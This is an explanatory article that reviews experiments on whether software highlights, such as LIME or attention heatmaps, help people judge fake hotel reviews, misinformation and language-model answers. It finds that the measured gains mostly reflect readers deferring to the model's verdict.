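# Do machine highlights help people detect misinformation?

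## What a machine highlight is and how its effect on readers is measured

A machine highlight is a visible mark, such as a coloured background, that software puts on particular words or sentences in a text. In work on misinformation (false or misleading content, whether or not its author means harm), the marks usually come from a model, which is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort texts into categories such as "true" and "false". The category the model assigns to a whole text is its verdict. An interface can show readers the verdict, the highlights or both, and readers then decide for themselves whether the text is misinformation.

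*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), an early experiment with highlights on hotel reviews, gives a common reason for keeping a person in charge: no government should have the power to block information automatically. People and models might also do better together than either would alone, because models pick up statistical patterns that people overlook, and people know things about the world that a model may lack. However, readers who see the highlights may simply go along with the machine.

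### What a mark can mean

Different tools might highlight different things for an invented story with the line "A miracle fruit cures diabetes, and doctors are hiding it." One might mark "miracle" because that word pushed a model towards the verdict "false", in which case the mark describes the model. Another might mark "doctors are hiding it" as manipulative wording, which is a judgement about rhetoric. A tool for fact-checkers might mark "cures diabetes" as a claim worth checking, without assessing whether it is true. A search tool might mark nothing in the story and instead mark a sentence in a clinical trial report that is evidence for or against the claim.

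All four kinds of highlight can look identical on screen, and a reader who mistakes one for another will draw the wrong conclusion. Highlights of manipulative wording are the easiest to misread. Da San Martino, Shaar and colleagues (2020), whose system *Prta* marks propaganda techniques in news, define propaganda as a deliberate attempt to influence opinion and point out that it can be true and even do good. Their demonstration includes a May 1940 speech by Winston Churchill, in which the software marks flag-waving and appeals to fear.

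### How software chooses the words

The simplest source of highlights is a linear classifier. It ignores word order and computes a score

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x records whether a word occurs in the text, each w is a weight learned from the training examples, and b is a constant. A positive total might mean "deceptive" and a negative one "genuine". Lai and Tan used a classifier of this type and marked the ten words in each review with the largest weights, ignoring the sign. In one version all ten had the same colour; in another, a heatmap, darker shades meant larger weights. They hid the sign on purpose, since showing which words counted towards "deceptive" would have given the verdict away. Because the score is just a sum, the weights are an exact account of how the model got there, although ten words are only part of the sum.

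Neural networks have no such sum, but many contain attention weights, numbers that set how strongly the network draws on each word as it combines information across a text. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, took these from BERT, a widely used language network, by averaging the weights of the 12 attention "heads" in its last layer. Attention weights run from 0 to 1, so they can indicate that a word affected the network's prediction but not which answer the word favored.

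LIME works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs the model on each copy, and fits a small linear classifier that approximates the model's outputs for texts close to the original. The classifier's coefficients serve as attribution scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to the output.

SHAP also removes words, but it divides the credit among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Suppose a model gives the headline "miracle cure" a 90% probability of being false. The probability is 20% with both words masked, 50% with only "miracle" visible, and 30% with only "cure" visible. Adding "miracle" first raises the probability by 30 points, and adding it second raises it by 60, so its score is the average, 45. Adding "cure" raises it by 10 points or 40, so its score is 25. The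 two scores sum to 70, the full rise from 20% to 90%. With more words, the method averages over every order in which they could be added. A 20-word headline has over a million combinations of visible and masked words, so in practice SHAP approximates the scores. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes SHAP as rigorous but slow, and LIME as giving up some precision for speed.

Other systems learn to highlight directly. For Prta, professional annotators marked 18 propaganda techniques in news articles totalling about 350,000 words and word-pieces. The model learned to label each word-piece with one of these techniques or none. A second output estimated whether the sentence contained any technique and suppressed marks in sentences unlikely to contain one.

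Researchers grade a program's highlights with precision, recall and F1. If a program marks ten phrases and four match the annotators' marks, its precision is 40%. If the annotators marked eight phrases in all, the program found half of them, so its recall is 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is about 44%. Prta's model scored 60.71 out of 100 at picking out sentences with propaganda and 22.58 at finding the exact fragment and naming the technique. Readers using a system like this can therefore expect many misplaced or missing marks. Because F1 only compares a program's marks with annotators' marks, it doesn't measure what readers do with them.

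The newest way to produce highlights is to prompt a large language model to quote the suspicious phrases and, often, to add a free-text explanation. Because this method needs no special training data and produces fluent results, its output is the hardest to accept without checking.

### True words that predict falsehood

In the hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a strong sign of a fake, even though the hotels really were in Chicago. Lai and colleagues' explanation is that people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. The model had learned a statistical pattern in one collection of texts that might not hold in another.

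In *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (2025), both LIME and SHAP identified "vaccine", "hoax" and "fake" as the words behind a news detector's decisions. The paper presents this agreement as a sign of reliability. The explanations may well describe the detector reliably, but these words don't show that an article is false, since an accurate article exposing a vaccine hoax would contain all three.

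Training labels can make this worse. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, collected headlines rated by the fact-checking site Snopes, searched Google for related articles, and gave each article the same label as the headline used to find it. They acknowledged that the labels were noisy. An article debunking a false rumour would be labelled false, and the model would learn to treat its vocabulary as a sign of misinformation.

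### When the marks misreport the model

A highlight is faithful if it marks what the model used, and plausible if the marks look sensible to a person. Highlights often have one property without the other.

Methods disagree about which words mattered to the same prediction. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, list the ten most important words in a restaurant review according to several methods. For BERT, the list from attention weights and the list from LIME share only the word "enough", and the attention list includes a full stop. For a linear classifier on the same review, the learned weights and LIME share five words of ten. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such conflicts to assumptions that users rarely see, such as whether a missing word should be replaced by a blank, an average or another word. They argue that every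 attribution method makes such assumptions, and that a heatmap means little unless they are stated.

When highlights disagree, some of them must be incomplete, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones. The usual test is to delete the marked words and see whether the model's output changes, or to keep only those words and see whether it stays the same. Both tests produce mangled texts unlike the model's training data. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) therefore built cases where it is known what the highlight should show, in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They gave a language model a passage that contradicted its stored knowledge, for instance that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. If the model then answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good highlight should reflect that.

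Two popular methods, attention weights and integrated gradients, did badly. Integrated gradients add up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank text to the real one. Both methods left about 91% of the uncertainty over whether the answer came from the passage or from memory, though both had scored well on the deletion tests. Masking one word at a time did better but inconsistently, removing about a fifth of the uncertainty in half of the pairings of model and dataset. With two long passages, every method also favoured either the earlier or the later one, regardless of which the model had used. The five models were small by current standards and the task was answering questions, so the figures may not carry over to news verdicts. But many misinformation tools use the same scoring methods to decide which words to colour.

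When a language model reports its own reasons, the report is also generated text, so it may not show what the model relied on. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten open models. Each model labeled a text, was told to edit it as little as possible to change that label, and then labeled the edited version. If the label flipped, the edit had touched something the model relied on. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the share of flips. But when the prompt had the models name their key reasons before editing, the edits overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked and flipped the label less often. A prompted highlighter does something similar when it names key words, so marks that look sensible are weak evidence that the model relied on the marked words.

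Such explanations do carry information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps a second model predict the first one's behaviour on altered inputs, and found gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

Designers also simplify highlights to make them easier to read. Mohseni and colleagues removed very small scores from their heatmaps for this reason, and acknowledged that doing so made the heatmaps less faithful to the model.

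### Automation bias

Readers may rely too much on highlights of any kind. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) quotes the standard definition, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as distrusting a true sentence because the software highlighted it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as overlooking a false sentence that the software left unhighlighted.

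The research began with aircraft cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today (2000). Those without the computer did better than those with a very reliable but imperfect one. A related report, *Automation*, adds that the aid modestly improved performance on events where it made no error, so the harm came from events where it failed.

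Experience does not prevent these errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots made both kinds of error in flights, and some later "remembered" cues that had never appeared. Holding pilots accountable externally had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors.

The clearest numbers come from medicine. Lyell and colleagues had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs in nine simulated cases, each containing one dangerous prescription. Without computer alerts, the students missed the danger in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts cut this to 8.3%. When the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one, they missed the danger in 77.8% of cases and withheld the safe drug in 64.3%. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could easily open a reference work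 to check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which wrong suggestions from a simulated AI also misled qualified specialists. Among 27 radiologists reading mammograms, the suggestions cut the accuracy of the very experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of the inexperienced from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found underreliance to be more common across systems that pair people with AI. A highlight could reduce underreliance while increasing overreliance, and a single accuracy figure would not separate the two effects.

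### Why average accuracy misleads

The mixture can be written down. Let p be the model's accuracy, the share of items on which its verdict is right. Let a(right) be the person's accuracy on those items and a(wrong) the person's accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is then

A = p·a(right) + (1−p)·a(wrong)

Now suppose that highlights add g to the person's accuracy when the model is right and cost l when it is wrong. With highlights, the total becomes

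A′ = p·[a(right) + g] + (1−p)·[a(wrong) − l]

Subtracting A leaves a change of p·g − (1−p)·l. This is positive when p·g > l − p·l, which rearranges to p·(g + l) > l. So if g and l are both positive, highlights help only if

p > l/(g + l)

Here is an invented case. A reader judges 100 stories as true or false, and the model is right about 80 of them.

| Stories | Correct without highlights | Correct with highlights |
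|---|---|---|
| 80 where the model is right | 52 (65%) | 60 (75%) |
| 20 where the model is wrong | 11 (55%) | 5 (25%) |
| All 100 | 63 | 65 |

The highlights raise the average score by two points, but they help overall only if the model's accuracy is above 75%. That break-even point is 30/40, because readers gain 10 points (g) when the model is right and lose 30 (l) when it is wrong. If the model's accuracy dropped to 70% on an unfamiliar topic, the reader would score 62% without highlights and 60% with them.

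Worse, the table shows that with highlights the reader can no longer tell the model's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Each story has only two possible answers, so a reader who gets 25% right where the model is wrong agrees with it on 75% of those stories. The reader also agrees with it on 75% of the stories where it is right. Without highlights, the reader agreed with the model on 45% of the stories where it was wrong and 65% of those where it was right, which shows some ability to tell the two apart. The two extra correct answers with highlights come entirely from following a model that is usually right and would have got 80 correct on its own.

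The agreement rate, the share of items on which the person's answer matches the verdict, has the same weakness. It rises when people rely more on the verdict, whether or not that reliance is justified. Lai and Tan call this measure "trust", and in their experiment even highlights on randomly chosen words raised it.

The prescribing study provides measured values for g and l, which differ by type of error. For missed dangers, correct alerts produced a gain of 40.8 points and wrong ones a loss of 28.7, so the break-even point is about 41% and even a rather poor system would help. For safe drugs withheld, correct alerts produced a gain of 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant, and wrong ones a loss of 56.9, so the break-even point is near 96%. With a system that is right 80% of the time, prescribers would therefore catch more dangerous prescriptions but also deny patients more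 of the drugs they need.

Experimenters often set the model's accuracy, p, themselves. Mohseni and colleagues arranged their news stories so that one wrong prediction followed every three right ones, which fixed p at 75% for every participant. This makes the comparison between groups fair, but the study's average result holds for a model with that accuracy. Applying the result to a better or worse model requires knowing people's accuracy separately for items the model gets right and items it gets wrong.

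### Discernment and the suspicious reader

Highlights can also change how suspicious a reader is in general. Marks that suggest something is wrong may lead people to call more stories false, including true ones. Discernment is the ability to tell true stories from false ones, separate from any general tendency to answer "true" or "false".

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separates the two with a measure called d′ (d-prime). Let H be the share of false stories that a reader calls false, and F the share of true stories that the reader wrongly calls false. Then

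d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The idea behind the formula is that each story gives the reader some impression of falsity, stronger on average for false stories, and that the reader calls a story false when the impression passes a threshold. The distance between the two averages is d′. Moving the threshold changes H and F together and leaves d′ alone. The measure assumes that impressions of both kinds of story follow bell curves of equal width, which is only an approximation.

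A reader who calls 69% of false stories and 31% of true stories false has a d′ of about 1. If a week with highlights makes that reader suspicious of everything, they might call 89% of false stories and 60% of true stories false. They would catch far more false stories, but their d′ would still be about 1, because they would be more willing to say "false" without being better at telling false stories from true ones.

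If accuracy were the measure, the highlights' apparent effect would depend on the share of false stories in the test. If half are false, the reader's accuracy falls from 69% to about 65%. If four in five are false, it rises to about 80%, and the highlights appear to help. In a news feed where one story in ten is false, it would drop to about 45%.

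## Highlighted words in fake hotel reviews

Calling every item false beats guessing only when most items are false. Lai and Tan used a collection of hotel reviews that was half fake, so calling every review fake would have scored about 50%. Myle Ott and colleagues had built the collection for earlier research on 20 Chicago hotels. It contains 800 genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 fake ones by crowd workers, who had to imagine a stay. Lai and Tan trained a linear classifier on 80% of the reviews and tested it on the remaining 320, and it was right 87% of the time.

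They then showed people the same 320 reviews. Each condition had 80 crowd workers from the United States, who judged 20 reviews each, so every review received five judgements per condition. Nobody could take part twice. The workers earned a dollar, plus two cents for each correct answer, and took about 11 minutes on average. They first judged three practice reviews in the interface they would use, and saw the correct answer after each one.

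### Highlights without a verdict

Without help, workers judged 51.1% of the reviews correctly, which is no better than guessing. Decades of research on lie detection have found similar results.

The group with ten words marked in a single colour scored 55.9%, and the group with the heatmap scored 57.6%. Both scores were significantly better than the control group's, but the gains were small. Over 20 reviews, workers with the heatmap averaged little more than one extra correct answer. The heatmap did not significantly outperform the plain highlights, although Lai and Tan had expected the shading to help. A third group saw no marks but could compare each review with the two most similar ones from the training data, one genuine and one fake, both labelled. These workers took the longest, 14.4 minutes on average, and their score of 54.4% was not significantly better than the control group's.

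Readers learned from a note that classifiers use the highlighted words to classify a review as genuine or fake, but not which words suggested a fake. A reader who saw "my" and "bathroom" in blue could not tell from the highlights that one suggests a fake review and the other a real stay.

The practice reviews partly taught participants how to read the highlights. One of them was a fake in which "my" was highlighted many times, and a participant described looking for the same pattern in later reviews. Lai and Tan suspect that the highlights might not have helped without the practice reviews. The word "my" is a real cue to fakes in this collection. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), which used a similar detection task, gives an example in which the model linked "My" and "family" to fakes, perhaps because people inventing a stay write about things outside the hotel. But three practice reviews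 can teach only a few such cues, and readers who learn one this way may not know why it works.

The highlights contained more information than readers got from them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the experiment by comparing people with an ideal reasoner who knows how the highlights relate to the true answers. They estimate that this reasoner, given only the heatmaps or only the paired examples, would achieve 40–50% of the improvement over guessing that the full text allows. They describe the heatmaps as LIME output, but Lai and Tan used the classifier's own weights, so the estimate may not fit exactly what participants saw. They also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the text gains nothing from a highlight, because software computes the highlight from that text. Highlights can therefore help real readers only by making something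 easier to notice or use, and most readers in this experiment didn't know what to do with what they noticed.

### Real and random marks beside a verdict

Showing the verdict made a much bigger difference. Workers who saw the verdict alone scored 61.9%, and those who also read that the machine was about 87% accurate scored 74.6%. Three other groups saw the verdict without the accuracy figure. Those who also saw the paired examples scored 69.7%, and those who saw the heatmap scored 72.5%. Lai and Tan gave the last group a heatmap with the same number of words marked, but picked at random, and this group scored 69.3%.

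The table shows how often each group followed the verdict overall, when it was right, and when it was wrong. The "blind following" column is a calculation explained below.

| Shown with the verdict | Followed it | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Score from blind following | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 65.1% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 61.9% |
| Random heatmap | 73.4% | 74.5% | 65.9% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
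| Examples | 74.8% | 75.5% | 69.8% | 68.4% | 69.7% |
| Real heatmap | 78.7% | 79.4% | 74.1% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Stated accuracy | 79.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

Random highlights don't explain the classifier's verdict, yet they raised the rate at which people followed it from 64.4% to 73.4%. The real heatmap raised it to 78.7%, so the random highlights produced nearly two-thirds of the real heatmap's effect on agreement. Guo and colleagues estimated that, compared with the verdict alone, the real heatmap improved accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13) and the random one by 7 points (3 to 10).

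The real heatmap still had a significantly larger effect on agreement than the random one. Lai and Tan take this as a sign that people can get valuable information from the weights, beyond a placebo effect. That reading is doubtful because, compared with the random heatmap, the real one led people to follow right verdicts 4.9 percentage points more often and wrong verdicts 8.2 points more often. Readers evidently found the real heatmap more convincing, but if it had helped them judge the verdicts, they should have followed the wrong ones less often.

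### How much of the gain was deference

Suppose a reader follows the verdict 78.7% of the time, as the heatmap group did, but has no idea which verdicts are right. The reader is correct in 87% of the cases where they follow it and, since there are only two possible answers, in 13% of the cases where they reject it. The expected score is

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 ≈ 0.712

or about 71%, against the 72.5% that the group actually scored. For the group that saw only the verdict, the same sum gives 60.7%, against an actual 61.9%. Blind following therefore predicts that adding the heatmap will raise accuracy by 10.6 points, and the real gain was 10.6 points. That leaves nothing for better judgement to explain.

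In every row, the actual score is slightly higher than blind following predicts because people followed right verdicts a little more often than wrong ones. The real heatmap barely changed that gap, which was 5.1 points with the verdict alone and 5.3 with the heatmap. Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference between the heatmap group's trust in right and wrong verdicts, but the test could have missed a modest one because only about 210 of the 1,600 judgements in each condition concerned wrong verdicts. For the same reason, the significant gap with random marks is weak evidence that the marks made people better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

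Now replace the classifier with one that is right 60% of the time:

0.787 × 0.60 + 0.213 × 0.40 ≈ 0.557

Readers who followed the classifier just as often would score about 56%, which is worse than the classifier alone. The heatmap's advantage over the verdict alone would shrink from 10.6 points to about 3. These figures imply that the heatmap helps only when the classifier is right more than about 50% of the time. If the classifier were right only 40% of the time, the heatmap would do harm, and readers would score about 44%.

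These calculations assume that readers would not notice the drop in quality and adjust. Lai and Tan gave other groups false accuracy figures for the same classifier, and these participants adjusted little. People who were told that it was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing between two options, still followed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% among people who received no figure. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered the rate to 66.8%. However, the classifier was as accurate as before, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a model that they had seen fail repeatedly.

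The deference account also implies that highlights should add little where people are already as accurate as the model. Guo and colleagues analysed a second experiment, in which participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Everyone saw the model's verdict and its confidence, and some also saw highlights of the influential words. The highlights changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. On the book reviews, unaided people were right 88% of the time and the model 84% (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond AI advice*), so people had no accuracy to gain by following the model more often.

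In the hotel task, anyone who followed all of the model's predictions would have scored 87%, far above the best group's 74.6%. Berger and colleagues, who also reanalysed the hotel data, conclude that people were poor at telling the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones and followed the model too little. Following it more would by itself have raised their accuracy.

In the usual arrangement, a person sees the model's verdict and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the model judge each item separately, and if they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the verdict breaks the tie. On the hotel reviews, this procedure was roughly 68.5% accurate, about 6.6 points higher than showing people the verdict alone, even though the people were hardly better than chance. Two people flipping coins would do as well. The first coin would match the model half the time, and the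 second would match it in half of the remaining cases, so the final answer would be the model's three times in four. Since the model is right 87% of the time, the resulting accuracy is 0.75 × 0.87 + 0.25 × 0.13, or 68.5%. On this task, a procedure can therefore beat showing the verdict alone just by making the model's answer the final one more often.

Participants' opinions of the help are also a poor guide to whether it improved their judgement. In the group shown the verdict and heatmap, those who called the hints useful scored 77.6%, and the others scored 68.9%. The gap may mean that some people read the heatmap well, but people who find a hint useful probably also follow the verdict more often, and following this classifier's verdict was enough to raise their scores.

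### Teaching readers the cues

Readers may have failed because nobody had explained the highlights. In 2020, Lai and colleagues tested whether a lesson beforehand would help, using the same collection of reviews and a similar classifier, which was 86.3% accurate. Some participants read six guidelines drawn from scientific papers. For example, fake reviews tend to mention things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, and to use more superlatives, while genuine reviews include more physical details, such as descriptions of the bathroom. Other participants worked through ten example reviews. They guessed whether each was genuine, then saw the right answer and the classifier's prediction, with words that suggested a fake in red and words that suggested a genuine review in green.

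In a lab study of 16 engineering students, all eight who had seen the guidelines remembered and used a couple of them. Of the 12 who had seen examples, seven relied on memorised words or simple pattern matching, and all 12 were confused about why particular words counted. One reasoned aloud, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

Three preregistered experiments followed, each with 480 crowd workers, 80 per condition. In the first, people had a lesson or no lesson and then judged 20 reviews without help. Accuracy after the lessons was around 60%. It was higher with every version of the lesson than with none, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and for ten randomly chosen examples. Examples selected by two algorithms, one of which made important words recur at intervals, as in spaced learning, did no better than random ones. Of the people who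 had a lesson, 73.8% called it useful. This rose to 90% among those given both guidelines and examples, although they did not score significantly better than people given the other lessons.

In the second experiment, everyone took the combined lesson but received different help during the test. Participants did no better with blue highlights, which didn't show whether a word suggested a genuine or a fake review, than with no help. Red and green highlights, which did show this, raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Also showing the classifier's verdict, its accuracy and the guidelines brought no significant further gain.

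Lai and colleagues see this as good news for human control, since people did as well with coloured words as with an explicit verdict. But people may simply have followed the dominant colour. The classifier reaches its verdict by adding up word weights, so colouring the ten largest by sign and shading them by size nearly reveals the verdict. If the dominant colour always matched the verdict, a reader who followed it 78% of the time would score about 70% without having learned anything. Following the colours would also explain why adding the verdict made so little difference. The experiment did not distinguish this strategy from real understanding of the cues.

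Participants in this experiment followed the classifier's correct verdicts significantly more often than its wrong ones, which suggests they used some judgement. Of the 320 people who had the red and green highlights, 26 beat the classifier on the 20 reviews they judged, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. With only 20 reviews each, some of them must have done so by luck.

The third experiment compared highlights from different sources, with and without a lesson. Participants never saw a verdict. BERT, the neural network, detected fake reviews with 90.9% accuracy, better than the simple classifier, but its highlights helped people less. Highlights based on BERT's attention weights helped least. They couldn't show whether a word suggested a fake or a genuine review, but that can't be the whole reason, because BERT's LIME highlights did show this, in red and green, and still helped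 less than the simple classifier's. Lessons improved people's accuracy with all three kinds of highlight, but the best combination reached only about 70%.

The classifier happened to be right about all ten examples selected for the lessons. This flaw matters for overreliance because people never practised on a case where the classifier was wrong. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons did not establish proper trust in the machine and suggest that future lessons also cover its weaknesses.

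*Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) later tested a similar lesson with another kind of explanation. Participants judged ten reviews, then worked through ten more with answers and explanations. They did better when they judged the original ten again with explanations beside them, but part of the improvement may have come from reading those reviews a second time.

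### Fake reviews and false news

The writer of a fake review falsely claims to have stayed at the hotel. The review may still describe the rooms accurately, and a genuine guest may get the facts wrong. Lai and Tan point out that someone could create a deceptive review by copying a real one word for word. The words alone therefore can't always show whether a review is fake, and readers usually have little else to go on. But readers can check a false news story's claims against other sources. Lai and Tan say that detecting fake news takes other skills, such as fact-checking, and that news may not divide neatly into two classes.

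The fakes in this collection are also unusually uniform, because they all came from crowd workers with the same assignment. The classifier was trained and tested on reviews of the same 20 hotels, and its rules might fail even for hotels in another city. Lai and colleagues note that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might be a specific point of comparison. People who write false news have many motives and can change their style once they know what a detector looks for.

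The gap in accuracy between reader and model may also be different for news. People judged hotel reviews at chance level and the classifier was 36 points more accurate, which is close to the ideal case for deferring to a model. News readers know something about the subject and often have political loyalties. The model may also be much weaker. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, checked 40 political headlines and was right on 52% of them, counting "unsure" as an error. A reader who blindly followed verdicts of that quality as often as the heatmap group did would score about 51%, the same as the people who judged hotel reviews with no help.

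## Good and bad highlights: effects on speed and accuracy

The hotel experiments compared trained models' highlights with random ones. Most real software falls between the two, marking some passages that help and some that mislead. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) varied that mixture to find out how good highlights must be before they help.

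### Sorting documents

Crowd workers answered a yes-or-no question about each document. Some decided whether a scientific abstract described a study of people aged 60 or over, some decided whether an abstract described a study of technology for online social interaction, and some decided whether an Amazon review was about a book. Workers could normally answer from the document alone.

The highlights came from an earlier round, in which workers answered the same questions and marked the passages that supported their answers. Two researchers graded each passage as useful if it could help a reader answer correctly, neutral if it gave no help, and bad if it could lead a reader to the wrong answer. One group then worked without highlights. In four other groups, the share of documents with useful highlights was 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% respectively, and the rest had neutral or bad ones. A sixth group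 saw everyone's marks combined on each document, with darker shading on words that more people had marked. Altogether, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgements.

| Question | Median accuracy, no highlights | Median accuracy, 100% useful | Median seconds, no highlights | Median seconds, fastest group with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults? | 67% | 78% | 12.75 | 12.41 (combined marks) |
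| Online social technology? | 67% | 67% | 32.52 | 18.51 (0% useful) |
| About a book? | 94% | 94% | 15.62 | 9.45 (100% useful) |

Useful highlights saved time on two of the three questions. Workers who saw only useful highlights judged the book reviews about 40% faster than workers who saw none, and on the technology question nearly every group with highlights was significantly faster. Highlights saved no significant time on the question about older adults. Workers without highlights already answered that question faster than the other two, and Ramírez and colleagues believe it took less effort than the technology question because workers could scan for phrases such as "aged 60 and older".

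Accuracy did not rise significantly above the no-highlights level on any question. The difference between 67% and 78% on the question about older adults could easily have arisen by chance, because each group had only about 70 workers, who judged about eight abstracts each. A real gain of a few points could also have gone undetected. On the book question, accuracy had little room to improve, partly because workers had to get every test item right before they could continue.

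Poor highlights lowered accuracy. On the technology question, workers with no useful highlights were significantly less accurate than workers with only useful ones. On the book question, the group with 33% useful highlights was significantly less accurate than every other group, including the group with no useful highlights.

Workers may learn to ignore highlights that never help, which could explain that last result. Ramírez and colleagues suggest this as the reason the 0% group was also faster than the 33% group. If one highlight in three is useful, workers have a reason to keep looking at the highlights, and the bad ones can still mislead them.

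The scores for individual documents only partly support misplaced trust as the explanation. On the technology question, workers' F1 score for picking out relevant abstracts was 0.72 without highlights and about 0.7 with neutral highlights, so these did little harm. With bad highlights, F1 dropped to 0.33 in the 0% group, 0.18 in the 33% group and 0.55 in the 66% group. If misplaced trust alone caused the drop, it should have been largest in the 66% group, whose members had the most reason to trust the highlights, but it was smallest there. The abstracts with bad highlights may also have differed from the rest, and F1 tends to be low when few documents are relevant.

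Faster times don't necessarily mean that the highlights helped. On the technology question, the workers with no useful highlights were the fastest, so their speed can't have come from highlights that led them to the answer. Some of them may have read less.

### Longer tasks

Ramírez and colleagues then made the technology question harder by using only long abstracts and giving each worker more of them. They compared no highlights with highlights that were useful on 83% of the documents. With six abstracts to a page, the highlights cut the median time from 23.43 seconds to 13.09 (44%). With three to a page but twice as many pages as before, they cut it from 31.45 seconds to 20.65 (34%). Median accuracy was 67% in every group.

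Highlights also made the work look easier. When pages had six abstracts, 41% of the workers assigned to the highlighted version took the task, compared with 23% of those assigned to the plain version. This makes accuracy harder to compare, because the workers who accepted the plain version were probably more committed than average.

Highlights probably saved time without improving accuracy because they only help workers find the relevant passage. A highlight can show where an abstract describes its aims, but the worker must still decide whether, say, a study of video calls counts as "online social interaction". Someone who reads the whole abstract will find the passage anyway. There is some evidence that people get better at using highlights, since workers who had them made fewer mistakes as they went on and workers without them did not.

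News stories are harder because a fabricated story may contain no sentence that reveals it as false, whereas in these tasks a useful passage could contain enough information to answer the question. Saving time may also be a drawback if readers would have spent that time checking the story.

### Highlights made by software

People had chosen the highlighted passages in those experiments, but in a further test with 1,035 workers and 8,129 judgements, Ramírez and colleagues used three programs to choose them. Two were summarisers that picked out a document's most important sentence, and the third was a version of BERT trained to find the answer to a question in a text. The researchers graded between 18% and 62% of the programs' highlights as useful, depending on the program and the question.

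None of these highlights significantly improved accuracy. They saved time on the technology question, but on the book question only a hand-picked set of useful machine highlights saved time. On all three questions, workers' F1 scores were lower with any single program's highlights than with none. On the book question, for example, scores were 0.89 to 0.91 with highlights and 0.94 without. Even with the hand-picked set, scores were slightly lower than with no highlights on two of the three questions.

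The question-answering program marked text even when there was no evidence to find. In an abstract that had nothing to do with online socialising, for example, it still marked the passage that came closest. Misinformation software that must find suspicious phrases in every article could likewise mark phrases in an accurate one. Today's language models are far better at choosing passages than these programs from 2018 and 2019, but designers still have to allow them to mark nothing.

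Some people took part more than once. The worker counts for the three sets of experiments add up to 2,627, but *Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,851 workers in total, including those who supplied the original marks. Good or bad highlights in one task may therefore have influenced how people treated highlights in the next.

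### Checking a language model's answers

A highlight can also connect a model's reasoning to its source. In *HoT* ("Highlighted Chain of Thought"), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to repeat a question with its key facts marked, then answer step by step and mark those facts again wherever the reasoning used them. The interface showed the marks as coloured highlights, so readers could trace a number in the answer back to the question.

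To test whether this helped people catch mistakes, the researchers recruited 63 undergraduate and graduate students. They assembled 120 answers, half of them wrong, to arithmetic problems and questions about a passage of text. Each answer had a version with highlights and an otherwise identical version without. Every student saw ten answers, all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes to decide whether each was correct. They could not use scratch paper or outside sources. This produced at most 630 judgements, fewer after the researchers dropped those made in under five seconds.

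| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Students' accuracy when the model was right | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Students' accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Students with highlights worked 24% faster and accepted more of the right answers. But they also accepted 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% among students without highlights. Since half of the answers were wrong, highlights cut accuracy over the whole test from about 75.5% to 69.7%. Students with highlights were more willing to accept answers and also somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′, calculated from these averages, falls from about 1.39 to 1.14).

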